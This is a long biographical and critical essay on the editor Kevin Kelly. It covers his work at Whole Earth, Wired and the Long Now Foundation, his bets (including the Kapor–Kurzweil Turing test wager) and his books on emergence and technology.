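# Kevin Kelly: his career at Whole Earth, Wired and the Long Now Foundation, his books, and his writing on AI

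## From travelling photographer to editor of the Whole Earth Review, 1971 to 1990

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American editor and writer on technology. He edited the *Whole Earth Review* in the 1980s, was the first executive editor of the magazine *Wired* and helped start the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. He is known in the debate about artificial intelligence for arguing publicly against the idea that a superhuman AI, a machine more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, will arrive suddenly and take over.

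### Asia, a bicycle and two small businesses

Kelly himself is the main source for his early life. According to the *Biography* page on his website, he left the University of Rhode Island in 1971 after one year and then worked as a photographer in Asia. Between 1972 and 1979 he travelled through villages from Japan to Iran on about $2,500 a year, and he came back with 36,000 slides. In 1979 he had a conversion experience in Jerusalem, became a Christian, and rode a bicycle 5,000 miles across the United States. He later wrote about technology and religion together.

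He then started two businesses for people who travelled the way he did. *Walking Journal* (1981) was, by his account, the first American magazine about recreational walking. Nomadic Books (1982) was a mail-order company for hard-to-find budget travel information. He sold both in 1984, the year he joined Whole Earth.

### What Whole Earth was

Whole Earth was a family of catalogs and magazines that Stewart Brand, a veteran of San Francisco's psychedelic scene, began in 1968. Fred Turner, a communication scholar at Stanford, has written its history from interviews and archives. His *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (2005) recounts that Brand had just inherited $100,000 in stock when he noticed friends leaving the city for communes and began to imagine something like the L.L.Bean catalog for them.

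The first *Whole Earth Catalog* had 61 pages and listed 133 items, among them books by the designer Buckminster Fuller, a one-man sawmill and a $4,900 Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator. Brand called all of these "tools", meaning anything that helped individuals educate themselves and shape their own surroundings. The *Catalog* sold none of them. Each entry gave a short review, usually by Brand or a reader, with the price and a supplier's address. Readers also suggested products and sent letters, so Brand was in effect selling their knowledge to other readers. Within four years the *Catalog* had grown to more than 400 pages and sold over a million and a half copies.

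Alongside the saws, it recommended *Cybernetics*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Cybernetics is the study of how living and mechanical systems regulate themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it shuts off the heating once a room is warm. *From counterculture to cyberculture* (Turner, 2006) traces this style of thought to the military research laboratories of the Second World War and the cold war. Young people who detested the military adopted it because the picture of the globe as a single pattern of information seemed to them to promise harmony. Kelly came to the subject more directly, through his father, an executive at *Time* who used systems analysis in his work.

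A related idea is emergence, in which a whole, such as a beehive, behaves in ways that none of its parts do alone and that no central controller directs. Kelly kept returning to both ideas in his magazine work in the 1980s, and they later became the subject of his first major book, *Out of Control* (1994).

### How Kelly got there

Brand shut the *Catalog* down in 1971, at the height of its success, and started a magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*, in 1974. In a 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, he described its formula as "follow an editor's curiosity and don't get in the way of the writers." In 1983 the publisher Doubleday advanced him $1.3 million for a *Whole Earth Software Catalog*, which never earned the money back. Brand merged its companion magazine into *CoEvolution Quarterly*, and the combined magazine appeared in January 1985 as the *Whole Earth Review*.

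Kelly had been sending freelance articles to *CoEvolution Quarterly* since 1980, while living in Athens, Georgia. John Brockman, who runs the website Edge, remembers him from the early 1980s as a contributor to the *Software Catalog*. The June 1984 issue of *CoEvolution Quarterly* carried his article "Information as a Communicable Disease". By then he was also working on a long story about computer networks for *New Age Journal*. For that story he visited Brand's waterfront office in Sausalito, California, where he watched Brand log in to a conferencing system to read about the weather.

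That story, Kelly's *The Birth of a Network Nation* (October 1984), is the best early record of what he thought computers were for. He spent months dialling into conferences and bulletin boards that people ran from home, working from his house in Georgia. He compared one network to the cafés of old Paris and noticed that rank disappeared on a screen, where people could show status only by writing well. His strongest example was David Hughes, a retired English teacher in Colorado Springs, who put a proposed ordinance against working from home on his bulletin board. Some 250 extra callers read it in ten days, and 175 people turned up at the next council meeting. Kelly also reported the dull parts, such as a medical board with almost no new messages in a year.

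A note beside the article says Kelly had recently joined *CoEvolution Quarterly* as an editor and was helping to shape an experimental computer network. Some accounts put his hiring in 1983, but the note and his own chronology suggest 1984.

### Editing the magazine

According to the *Biography* page, Kelly edited the last *CoEvolution Quarterly* and the first *Whole Earth Review*, then ran the *Review* for six years and acted as publisher of the catalogs after Brand left. The magazine was small and, by his account, supported by its subscribers. It was less enthusiastic about computers than its later reputation suggests. The January 1985 issue, the first under the new title, carried several complaints about them, including "Six Grave Doubts About Computers" by Jerry Mander and a piece by Art Kleiner on the miseries of owning one.

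The July 1985 cover story, by Brand, Kelly and Kinney, was about digitally altered photographs. Magazines had begun to lay out pages on machines that digitized photographs, which made it tempting to improve the pictures. *National Geographic* had moved a pyramid in a photograph to fit its cover. Kelly telephoned *Time*, whose chief of operations told him that the magazine did not doctor photographs. He also called Lucasfilm, where a specialist in synthetic images suggested that a forged patch might be detectable because its background noise would not match the rest of the picture.

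Kelly argued that a century of reliable photography had been an anomaly. Print can carry a lie as easily as the truth, so readers had long since learned to judge text by who wrote it. They would now have to judge pictures the same way, because "You can't trust the medium; you can only trust the source". He expected engineers to build detectors for altered images, but thought few people would own one. A handful of publications would therefore sell "unaltered" photographs, much as grocers sell organic juice, and buyers would have to trust the label. Jay Kinney, the third writer, feared that people would tire of telling image from reality, which would give the advantage to whoever had the most powerful transmitters.

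The cover showed flying saucers over San Francisco. In *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything* (2008), Kelly recalled that the three had talked their way into free time on a $400,000 machine to make it. They suspected that ordinary people would one day do the same at home, and by 2008 Kelly wrote that any child could do a better job.

Kelly also approached virtual reality with both wonder and scrutiny. The Summer 1989 issue was about whether the body was obsolete, and Whole Earth Redux's *Corporate Corporeal* describes how Kelly and Brand tried on helmets for it, felt motion sick and stared at their own computer-drawn hands. Kelly was pleased to learn that the new medium already had an ailment. "A dream is not real until it has disadvantages, tradeoffs, and side effects," he wrote, an idea he would develop decades later. That year he also spent an evening at the company of virtual reality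 pioneer Jaron Lanier, who drew an imaginary room on a Macintosh in about two hours and then crawled around inside it. Kelly found the goggles heavy and the image about as good as an ageing colour television, but he was inclined to agree with Lanier that the experience might be powerful enough for someone to outlaw it.

Kelly's interest in artificial life, the attempt to build lifelike behaviour in computers and other materials, lasted longer. He camped outdoors during a workshop in Los Alamos, and wrote that the owls and rustling grass kept him both sceptical of the demonstrations and impressed by them. His notes from the second conference, *Perpetual Novelty*, ran in the Summer 1990 issue of the *Whole Earth Review*. They set out co-organizer Chris Langton's thesis that life is a process or a logic that doesn't depend on any particular material, which would mean that a program could be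 alive in the same sense as an ant. Kelly also wrote in that issue about Biosphere II, a sealed artificial ecosystem, and about desktop genetic engineering, and the editorial note grouped all three subjects as "autonomous worlds". Two years earlier the magazine had run "The Rights of Robots", by Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, with a line announcing that robot suffrage was near.

The *Biography* page goes further and calls the magazine under Kelly the first consumer title to report on virtual reality, artificial life, internet culture and several other subjects. The back issues show that it covered these subjects early, but the claim that it was first rests on Kelly's word. The biographical note on Edge repeats the claim in nearly the same sentences, so it adds no independent support.

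### The Essential Catalog and Signal

Kelly also oversaw four new versions of the *Whole Earth Catalog* in the late 1980s. The *Essential Whole Earth Catalog* (1986) selected the best tools and books for self-education from the older editions. He says he designed and published it; Jeanne Carstensen was its managing editor.

Carstensen and Kelly then put together the Winter 1987 issue of the *Review*, on communication, which became the trial run for a book. It covered virtual reality, home-recorded music, mail art and the ethics of musical borrowing, and included a piece by Kelly on games played by post. *Access to Tools* (2001), a reader's recollection, lists memes, fractals, smart drugs and challenges to copyright among the issue's topics and says the same list could serve any technology-and-culture magazine of 2001. The reader adds that the next issue moved away from the theme, so this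 was one of the magazine's several themes.

Kelly edited and largely wrote *Signal: Communication Tools for the Information Age* (1988), a 226-page catalog that reviewed fax machines, satellite television, mobile phones and online services. On his website he calls it a precursor of *Wired*, and the table of contents makes the claim plausible. The book started with ideas rather than equipment, covering symbols, information theory, cybernetics, self-organizing systems, chaos, artificial life, memes and computer viruses. Hackers had an entry among the programming tools. The Whole Earth Index lists later chapters with titles such as "Network Societies", "Information Civics" and "Mind Circuits". The premise throughout was that digital equipment came with a culture and a politics, and that general readers would want to know about all of it.

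*Wired* was very different from the *Whole Earth Review* in tone and looks. A mid-1990s profile in *Times Higher Education* described *Wired* as a long way from the *Review*'s message of simple living and compared its style to *GQ*. *Signal* had anticipated the subject matter of *Wired*, but not its glossy style.

### The Hackers' Conference

Kelly also brought people together for Whole Earth. In 1984 the journalist Steven Levy published *Hackers*, which described three generations of inventive programmers: students at MIT from 1959 on, the hardware builders of the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s, and the young game designers of the early 1980s. Levy wrote that they all shared an ethic, which included the beliefs that information should be free and that authority should be mistrusted. Most of them had never met. Turner writes in *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology* that Brand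 and Kelly read the book and decided to invite them. About 150 came for a weekend at Fort Cronkhite, just north of the Golden Gate Bridge. Kelly told Turner in 2001 that he had wanted to see whether hacking was "a precursor to a larger culture".

The guests argued mostly about money. Richard Greenblatt of MIT held that source code must always be free. Robert Woodhead would give away his programming tools but never his games. Brand observed that information wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable, and also wants to be free, because the cost of distributing it keeps falling. People have mostly quoted only the second half since. The meeting reached no agreement on business practice. But in Turner's reading, it improved hackers' reputation and gave the counterculture a claim on the computer industry that its actual dealings with the industry hardly justified. Reporters who had thought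 of hackers as isolated and possibly criminal went home and described them as cultural rebels.

The conference took place in 1984. Turner gives that date and cites press reports from that year. The *Biography* page gives 1984 in its main text but 1985 in its chronology.

### The WELL

Many of those programmers later joined the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or WELL, which opened in 1985. Larry Brilliant, whose company sold conferencing software, wanted an existing community to test it on, so he offered Brand a computer, the software and half of any profit. Users dialled in by modem to a single machine in the magazine's Sausalito office and typed messages into ongoing discussions. They paid eight dollars for a subscription and two dollars an hour, when other systems charged about twenty-five.

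Kelly sat on the WELL's board from the start. In 1993 he recalled seven design goals, which Turner reprints:

- It should be free, or as cheap as the team could make it.
- It should make a profit.
- It should be open-ended.
- It should govern itself.
- It should design itself, with early users shaping the system for later ones.
- It should be a community in the spirit of the Whole Earth publications.
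- Business users should be its "meat and potatoes".

The fifth goal applied cybernetics to management, since what people did with the system would feed back into what it became. Kelly thought the sixth had worked out fine. He called the seventh "Wrong", because for several years a main source of income was Grateful Dead fans, who talked about the band constantly. The list was written eight years later and may be tidier than the planning was, but how the managers ran the system supports the goal of self-government. They could expel members but did so only three times in the first six years, and they let each person back.

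The WELL never had many users, perhaps 6,600 by 1992, but it gave free accounts to journalists. Turner credits that decision with much of the WELL's influence on how the public imagined online life. In its opening years the WELL was a bulletin board on one computer, so the claim on Kelly's website that it offered the first public access to the internet cannot apply to that period. Turner's 2006 book names Kelly, Brand, Howard Rheingold, Esther Dyson and John Perry Barlow among the most-quoted spokespeople for a countercultural vision of the internet.

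### Cyberthon

The last of these gatherings was Cyberthon, a 24-hour virtual-reality event that Kelly created with Cheryl Nash. According to his website, it assembled every virtual-reality prototype then in existence and let 400 guests try them, which was the lay public's first chance to do so. The guests came by invitation, however, so the event was not fully public. The page gives both 1989 and 1990 as the date. The later date fits better with the *Review*'s report, "Cyberthon 1.0" by Richard Kadrey, which appeared in the Spring 1991 issue. Kelly had given up the editorship by then and was working on *Out of Control*.

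## Wired and the Long Now Foundation: two institutions he helped start

In 1992, before he had finished *Out of Control*, Kelly became executive editor of *Wired*, which had not yet published an issue. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, an American couple, had conceived the magazine in Amsterdam while working on *Electric Word*, a magazine about language technology and the people behind it. They spent a year trying to raise money without success. They planned to sell both computer and lifestyle advertising, which no computer or lifestyle magazine then did, and publishers and venture capitalists turned them down. Nicholas Negroponte, head of the MIT Media Lab, agreed to invest after seeing a prototype in February 1992. By September the couple had rented a loft in San Francisco and hired their first staff, including Kelly.

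On his *About* page (2026), Kelly says he "helped co-found" *Wired*, which is generous. Rossetto and Metcalfe had the idea, worked out a business plan with Ian Charles Stewart and found their first backers before they had any employees. Kelly's biography on the Long Now Foundation's *People of Long Now* page says he "helped launch" the magazine, which fits better because he was one of about a dozen people who got the first issue out in January 1993.

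### Editing Wired

An executive editor ranks below the editor in chief and usually works on the articles themselves, picking subjects, finding writers and reworking drafts. Rossetto was both editor and chief executive, so he made the final decisions about the content and the business.

Kelly's influence is easiest to see in the list of contributors. Six authors in the first issue had written for the *Whole Earth Review*. One of them, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, was on the cover with a story about military simulations, and another, Stewart Brand, interviewed the critic Camille Paglia. William Gibson, who had also written for Whole Earth, contributed a report within the year on Singapore, which banned it. Kelly also kept writing for the *Whole Earth Review*, whose Summer 1993 issue carried his article on electronic money and a set of "Unthinkable Futures" he had written with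 the musician Brian Eno.

*Wired* began as a quarterly and became a monthly within its first year. It won the National Magazine Award for General Excellence in 1994, for that first year, and again in 1997. Kelly worked there when it won both awards, but they honoured the whole magazine, including John Plunkett's fluorescent and metallic design.

### The argument over its politics

The best-known attack on the early *Wired* came from London. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) argued that West Coast writers, hackers and capitalists had combined the free spirit of the hippies with the ambition of the yuppies through a belief that technology would bring freedom by itself. They thought this ideology appealed to well-paid technical workers on short contracts, who had the autonomy of artisans but no job security. In their view, it also required believers to overlook the racism,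 poverty and pollution around them.

They called *Wired* the monthly bible of this class and accused it of uncritically reprinting the views of Newt Gingrich, then the Republican leader of the House of Representatives. They also attributed to Kelly, whom they identified by his job title of executive editor, the view that the invisible hand of the market and the blind forces of Darwinian evolution were the same thing. If so, a government that interfered with markets would be defying nature.

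Their main evidence against this was that the American state had paid for most of the internet's first twenty years, defence budgets had subsidised generations of computers, and hobbyists had invented the personal computer and much of the early software. Private companies had mattered too, but as one part of a mixed economy.

Rossetto replied in the magazine *Mute* in 1996 with "19th Century Nostrums are not Solutions to 21st Century Problems". The jibe had some basis, since Barbrook has discussed his debt to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* in an interview in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023). But the point about public money holds whatever one thinks of Marx, and Rossetto needed to answer it because his magazine, *Wired*, told readers to keep government out of the way.

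The charge against Kelly himself persisted. Sirius (1998), interviewing him for Salon in *What does technology want?*, recalled that critics had connected *Out of Control* with Wired's libertarian leanings and read it as a case for mercilessly Darwinian free enterprise. Other writers objected to the magazine's optimism. Betteridge, in *The New Victoriana*, complained that the futurist Peter Schwartz had written a feature dismissing the casualties of progress, who would again be the world's poorest people.

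### A forecast that failed

Kelly also wrote for *Wired*. In "Push!", a March 1997 cover story, he and Gary Wolf predicted the end of the web browser, and the magazine told readers on its cover to kiss theirs goodbye. Instead of fetching pages one at a time, people would have news, entertainment and advertising sent to whatever screen was nearby. The product most associated with the idea was PointCast, a program that displayed headlines on idle office screens. Its owners sold it two years later for a small fraction of what News Corporation had reportedly offered.

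The headline claim was wrong, since people still use the browser every day nearly thirty years later. Kelly and Wolf were closer to right about the habit they described. Phones now deliver alerts and endless feeds that nobody requests item by item, but these developed alongside the browser and did not replace it.

### Leaving the post

*Wired*'s parent company tried and failed twice in 1996 to sell shares to the public. Its investors took control from the founders, Rossetto and Metcalfe, in March 1998, and Condé Nast then bought the magazine for $90 million. Kelly stayed on as executive editor until 1999. By 2002 *Wired* was calling him its editor at large, and his present title is Senior Maverick. He still writes for the magazine occasionally but says he has "no duties there".

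### The Long Now Foundation

While *Wired* reported on the newest things, Kelly helped Brand start the Long Now Foundation, which plans in units of 10,000 years. It began in 1996 as the Clock/Library Project. Brand hoped it would be like a photograph of the whole Earth, but for time, and would "help get civilization out of its pathologically short attention span", a phrase the foundation still quotes. The foundation writes years with five digits, so 1993, the year *Wired* began, becomes 01993.

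Kelly was a charter member of the Long Now Foundation's board, but the foundation does not count him among its founders. Its *Board* page, as of July 2026, lists Brand and Eno as cofounders, and the older list of people gives the same title to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Both include Kelly without that title. The older list has him as co-chair of the board with Katherine Fulton, a role he dates to after January 2019. By July 2026 he was an ordinary member again.

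The clock was Hillis's idea. He described it in *Wired* in 1995 as a clock that would tick once a year, with a hand for the centuries and a cuckoo for each millennium. The design has changed considerably since then. The full-size version is meant to sit inside a mountain in West Texas, on land owned by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Temperature differences between day and night supply the energy to keep time, while visitors wind the machinery that shows the date and rings the bells. The ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 different orders, almost enough for a different order on every day of the 10,000 years.

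The clock is meant to make people ask what else could last that long, and who would look after it. The foundation's talks address the same questions. The series has featured more than 400 speakers, and Wikipedia's *Kevin Kelly (editor)* lists two appearances by Kelly, in 2006 and 2014. The library has progressed more slowly. As the foundation entered its second 25 years, its leaders were still writing that it was time to create it.

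### What Kelly wanted it to be

In January 2019 Kelly wrote a list of principles he thought should guide the foundation. He shared them only internally until August 2026, when he published them on The Technium as *88 Prompts for Long Term Thinking*. Most are one sentence long, and together they give a fuller picture of his aims than anything on the foundation's pages.

Kelly wanted the foundation to take a long-term perspective instead of planning the future. He wrote that a plan is a kind of answer, which goes stale as conditions change, while a long-term perspective is a kind of question, which people can keep reopening. On this view, the best choice today is one that leaves more choices for later, and the foundation should focus on the processes that produce outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. One prompt is to design a system so that 90 per cent of its benefits arrive "after we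 are all dead". Another is that the real risk to civilization is serious forgetting, not serious errors, which is a good reason to build a library.

The prompts also suggest that Kelly is more than a simple enthusiast for markets. In one, he asks for governance that protects slow infrastructure so that faster things can be free. But he wrote it 24 years after *The Californian Ideology*, so it is weak evidence of what he believed as an editor.

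Other prompts are harder to accept as they stand. Kelly assumes that progress is real and that descendants will have better tools for fixing what the living cannot. He writes that small gains, compounding over a long time, can overcome even large disasters. This is true of setbacks, but a disaster that destroyed the means of making gains would leave nothing to compound, and Kelly doesn't argue in the prompts that such a disaster is unlikely. He had already bet money that one version of it would not happen.

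### The bet with Kirkpatrick Sale

Kelly's model was a wager between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In 1980 Ehrlich bet that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years as a growing population used them up. Simon bet that they would not, and in 1990 he won $576.07. Karpf, who has read *Wired*'s whole back catalogue, points out in his critical history *the two bets* that Simon was lucky with the dates. Economists later ran the same bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich's side won 63 per cent of the time. *Wired*'s admiring 1997 profile of Simon left out this kind of doubt.

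By then Kelly had found a pessimist to challenge, as Julian Simon had challenged Paul Ehrlich. Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian of the Luddites (English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century), had smashed computers with a sledgehammer in public. His book *Rebels Against the Future* warned that industrial civilization would soon collapse. Kelly interviewed him for Wired's June 1995 issue and pressed him for a date. Sale had never thought about one. He recalled in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019) that he had blurted out 2020 because it had a "nice familiar ophthalmological ring" and seemed far away.

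Sale then listed three signs by which to recognise the collapse:

- The dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, in a depression many times worse than that of 1930.
- The poor would rise against the rich, both within countries and between them.
- Environmental disasters would be severe enough to make places such as Australia unlivable.

Kelly bet him $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of the three. Bill Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the cheques and later agreed to judge.

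In *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, Kelly (2021) printed the ruling that Patrick sent on the last day of 2020. Patrick scored the bet in rounds, like a boxing match. He gave the environment to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and the warmest year on record. He gave the economy to Kelly without much hesitation, since the major currencies were sound and the American stock market had recently hit a record. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, because of terrorism, riots and armed political unrest. That put Sale slightly ahead on rounds. Patrick called the result "a squeaker" but declared Kelly the winner, because the bet required all three disasters to converge and they had not.

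In his defence, Kelly argued that the pandemic showed how well civilization worked, because billions of people had changed their behaviour at once and scientists had produced remedies in under a year. He said the poor had not rebelled because most of them had become less poor, even as the gap between them and the rich widened. He conceded half a point on the environment. He also regretted the word "close", which he called arbitrary and said he would never have allowed in a written contract. But he had immediately repeated it in the original interview, which Elon University preserves in a collection of predictions, saying "We won't even be close. I'll bet on my optimism."

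Karpf thinks that sentence changes what the bet was about. If Kelly was betting on optimism, the fair test is whether the world got better or worse between 1995 and 2020, and Karpf sees more inequality, more instability and worse environmental damage. This is a reasonable reading of the spirit of the exchange, but it wouldn't make Sale the clear winner either. Currencies did not become less stable in any obvious way, and Karpf does not deal with the fall in world poverty, which is Kelly's best evidence. The result establishes only that Sale was wrong about a triple collapse by 2020. The bet's terms didn't test Kelly's larger claim that technology makes life steadily better.

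Sale took a year to concede, and eventually agreed to send a cheque to the Long Now Foundation. Kelly had meanwhile offered him double or nothing on a new bet for 2045, which Sale did not take. Kelly expects that by then poverty and war between nations will be rare and most energy will be renewable.

### Long Bets

Long Bets should prevent the sort of trouble that arose over "close". Brand and Kelly set it up in 2001 as an offshoot of the Long Now Foundation and presented it publicly the following spring. As *Wired* explained in 2002, someone makes a grand claim, a sceptic asks whether they would bet on it, and the site keeps the terms public until the bet is settled. Each side argues its case and puts up at least $200, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. In *Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand on the Long Now*, a blogger who heard them speak that April picked out accountability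 and continuity as the main points.

The actor Ted Danson won the first bet to be settled, the Long Now Foundation reported, after the Boston Red Sox took the 2004 World Series. Other bets will take longer. In one, Hillis and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold disagreed about whether the universe will eventually stop expanding. In his own entry, Kelly predicted that the downtowns of American cities will look much the same in 200 years, according to Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel. That is a surprisingly conservative guess from a writer on technology.

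Long Bets has a flaw as a way of giving to charity. Gwern notes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the stakes earn a cautious return and that half of this return goes to the Long Now Foundation, on top of a $50 fee for each prediction. The longer the bet, the more likely the charity would have done better if the bettor had invested the money and donated it later. Gwern's example is the bet between the investor Warren Buffett and Ted Seides, in which Buffett predicted that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds. Gwern estimates that leaving the stakes with Long Bets would have cost about $800,000 in lost returns, but Buffett had them invested elsewhere. Long Bets therefore makes more sense as a public record of who predicted what than as an investment.

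### Kapor, Kurzweil and a game of basketball

The site opened with a bet about AI, though Kelly was not a party to it. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who has also served on the Long Now board, predicted in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would, with $20,000 at stake. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper, judges converse by text with people and machines and try to tell which is which. Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or who should judge them, so Kapor and Kurzweil had to write their own rules.

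*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets those rules out in full. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of conversation. All four candidates may invent a life story. The computer then has to clear two hurdles:

- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

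The second requirement makes the test much stricter, because a machine could fool two judges and still lose if they found most of the real people more convincing. Two hours also gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer and look for contradictions, which a brief chat does not.

Kurzweil has held to that standard even when a weaker one would have suited him. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and posted the transcript (Press and Appearances, *How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). He expected a long run of dubious claims before a real pass. The bet was still open in late 2025. At that time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning, in answer to a question posted by Barnett (2020).

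Kelly made his latest wager early in 2026, betting against the writer Craig Mod, who felt sure that robots would soon play basketball better than people. Writing on *The Technium* in September, Kelly called Mod's prediction reasonable, given how quickly robots had learned to sprint and kick balls.

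## The books and the blog The Technium: a theory of technology

Kelly developed one idea, emergence, in his main books over more than twenty years. He applied it first to machines and economies, then to business, and finally to technology as a whole.

### Out of Control

Kelly dates *Out of Control* to 1994, though some sources give 1992. In the book, he argues that machines and economies come to work like living things as they get more complex. He says people can grow such systems from small parts but can't run them from the centre.

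One of his main examples is a swarm of bees looking for a new home, which the bees choose without the queen. A few scouts inspect hollow trees and gaps in walls, then return and dance on the surface of the swarm, with livelier dances for better sites. Other bees check the sites with the liveliest dancers and join the dance if they agree, which sends more bees to look. Eventually one site has the biggest crowd, and the whole swarm flies there, with the queen following. The swarm has in effect compared all the sites, though hardly any bee has seen more than one.

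In the last chapter, *The Nine Laws of God*, Kelly condenses such cases into nine rules for making something complex. One is to control from the bottom up. In a network where everything happens at once, problems move too fast for a central authority, so order has to come from many small local acts. Another is to "grow by chunking", which means starting with a simple system that works and adding parts that can each run independently. Kelly warns that attempts to install a market economy or an intelligence all at once will fail, because the parts need time to be tested against one another. A third is to pursue several goals and settle for "good enough" on each.

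An engineer could follow the rule about chunking, but other rules mostly describe success after the fact. For example, Kelly tells would-be creators to keep a system poised between rigidity and collapse, but admits that how to find that point is still a mystery.

He looked back at the book in *Still Out of Control* (2021), an essay he updated in May 2026. He most regrets the title, which sounds negative and suggests a loss of control, when he meant a new kind of control. He never found a better one. He also regrets leaving out social networks and the news. American reviewers mostly ignored the book, he thinks because it came out before most people had heard of the internet, when few reporters covered technology. The Chinese translation arrived just as entrepreneurs in China were starting to build large systems from scratch, and it became a bestseller.

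Kelly stands by the nine principles, but the field has moved more slowly than he expected. In the early 1990s he would have guessed that researchers would by now have answered at least one of several basic questions, such as how to measure complexity or how to build a system that raises its own complexity. They have not, and the only major breakthrough he sees in recent decades is neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. They have worked better than anyone predicted, and Kelly calls them a perfect example of what he wrote about.

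Neural networks fit Kelly's theory only in part. Nobody programs a network's abilities by hand, and no single unit has them. But one company usually trains a large network, on data it has selected, by reducing a numerical measure of error. That involves much more central direction, and more optimization, than Kelly recommends in his nine laws.

### New Rules for the New Economy

Kelly turned the same principles into business advice in *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998). He advised firms to decentralize ("Embrace the Swarm") and to give things away because attention had become scarce ("Follow the Free"). A Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book smart but confusing. In *New, New Rules for the New, New Economy* (2008), Kelly declined to retract any of it, though he thought "Network Economy" might have made a better title. Two of the rules are in tension. Kelly expected power to move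 away from the centre, but he also expected early success in a network to bring further success, and that second process helps explain why a few very large companies now dominate search and social media.

### The blog and the thousand fans

Kelly launched The Technium in 2005 and used it to write his next book in public. In February 2006, Wright noted in *Amish Technophilia* that Kelly had resumed "blogging his book-in-progress" after a long break. The new post was about the Amish, Christian communities known for refusing cars and mains electricity. Kelly published a longer essay on them in February 2009 and a chapter in 2010. He asked his readers questions as he wrote and got hundreds of replies.

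The best-known post on the blog has little to do with the book. In *1,000 True Fans* (2008), Kelly argued that an artist can make a living without a hit. He defined a true fan as someone who will buy anything the artist produces, and the sum is simple:

fans needed = yearly income needed ÷ yearly profit per fan

An artist who wants $100,000 a year needs $100 from each of 1,000 fans, $50 from each of 2,000, or $200 from each of 500. A duo needs twice as many fans as a soloist. Someone who gained one fan a day would reach 1,000 in under three years.

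The sum works only if fans pay the artist directly. If a publisher passed on a tenth of the money, the same artist would need 10,000 fans. In 2008 Kelly assumed each fan would *spend* $100, less "some modest expenses", but his revised essay requires $100 of *profit* from each, which is much harder for anyone who has to print books or press records. He admits that the true number could be ten times higher or lower, and that many artists don't want to look after fans. In *1,000 True Fans?* (2020), the investor Li Jin suggested 100 fans instead, who would each have to pay $1,000 a year to provide the same income.

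Kelly has tried the method himself. According to the *Biography* page, fans on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter gave $600,000 in 2021 towards *Vanishing Asia*, his three-volume collection of 9,000 photographs. By his formula, that equals a year's support from 6,000 true fans. But this was a single campaign, the money had to cover the production of a 1,000-page work, and Kelly had spent fifty years taking the pictures and several decades becoming well known. The campaign shows that devoted readers will pay a lot for an unusual book, but it doesn't show that an unknown photographer could live on their support.

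### What Technology Wants

*What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010) extended the argument of *Out of Control* from particular systems to all of them together. Kelly somewhat reluctantly coined the word "technium" for the "greater, global, massively interconnected system of technology vibrating around us." The technium includes machines, software, law and art, along with the tendency of inventions to lead to more inventions. Radar, for example, is one technology within the technium, which also includes the factories that make radar and the patent system that protects it.

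Kelly's boldest claim is that this system has become slightly independent of the people who made it. He lists five signs of autonomy: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control of one's own goals and self-improvement. He counts any one of them as some autonomy, and concedes that no technology yet has all five. This is a low standard, since a self-sealing tyre would meet it by repairing itself. Some of his evidence is also weak. He reports that engineers cannot trace a small share of the errors in network traffic to any cause, and concludes that "The technium is whispering to itself", but the lack of a known cause does not support that conclusion.

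Kelly's better argument rests on how inventions depend on one another. In a 2014 talk, *Technium Unbound*, he illustrated it with Thomas Thwaites, an artist who tried to build a toaster from raw materials. Thwaites smelted copper ore in his back garden and moulded a plastic case. His toaster cost about $2,000, compared with about $30 for one from a shop, and worked for thirty seconds. An ordinary toaster is cheap because mines, refineries and factories already exist to supply its parts.

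Kelly thinks ideas work the same way. A new idea is usually the last small addition to a network of older ones, and once the rest are in place, many people can add it. Inventors therefore often arrive at the same thing independently and around the same time. At least two dozen came up with the light bulb, and if any one of them had failed, another would have succeeded soon afterwards. Kelly concludes that technology follows a largely fixed course, and that a second run of history would produce much the same inventions.

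The last step goes further than the evidence. The many light bulbs show that one was bound to appear soon given the electrical knowledge of the nineteenth century, but not that people were bound to acquire that knowledge. To support the larger claim, Kelly needs inventions that appeared in societies that had no contact with each other. He offers some, such as the blowgun and the abacus, but there are far fewer of these.

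### Lessons from the Amish and the Unabomber

Even if technology has a direction of its own, people still have to decide how to live with it. Kelly looked for answers among two kinds of people who refused technology.

Kelly visited the Amish several times and, in *Amish Hackers*, described them as ingenious tinkerers. Amish workshops buy electric blenders and replace the motors with ones that run on compressed air. His closing list of lessons begins with two habits he admired: the Amish refuse more new things than they accept, and they judge a device by experience instead of theory.

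Kelly did not think the rest of the world could adopt technology as slowly as the Amish, who can wait decades to see how a machine affects their neighbours. Humanity as a whole has no other group to observe first. According to Reagle's review of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly recommends trying new things immediately, assessing them continually and correcting any harm quickly.

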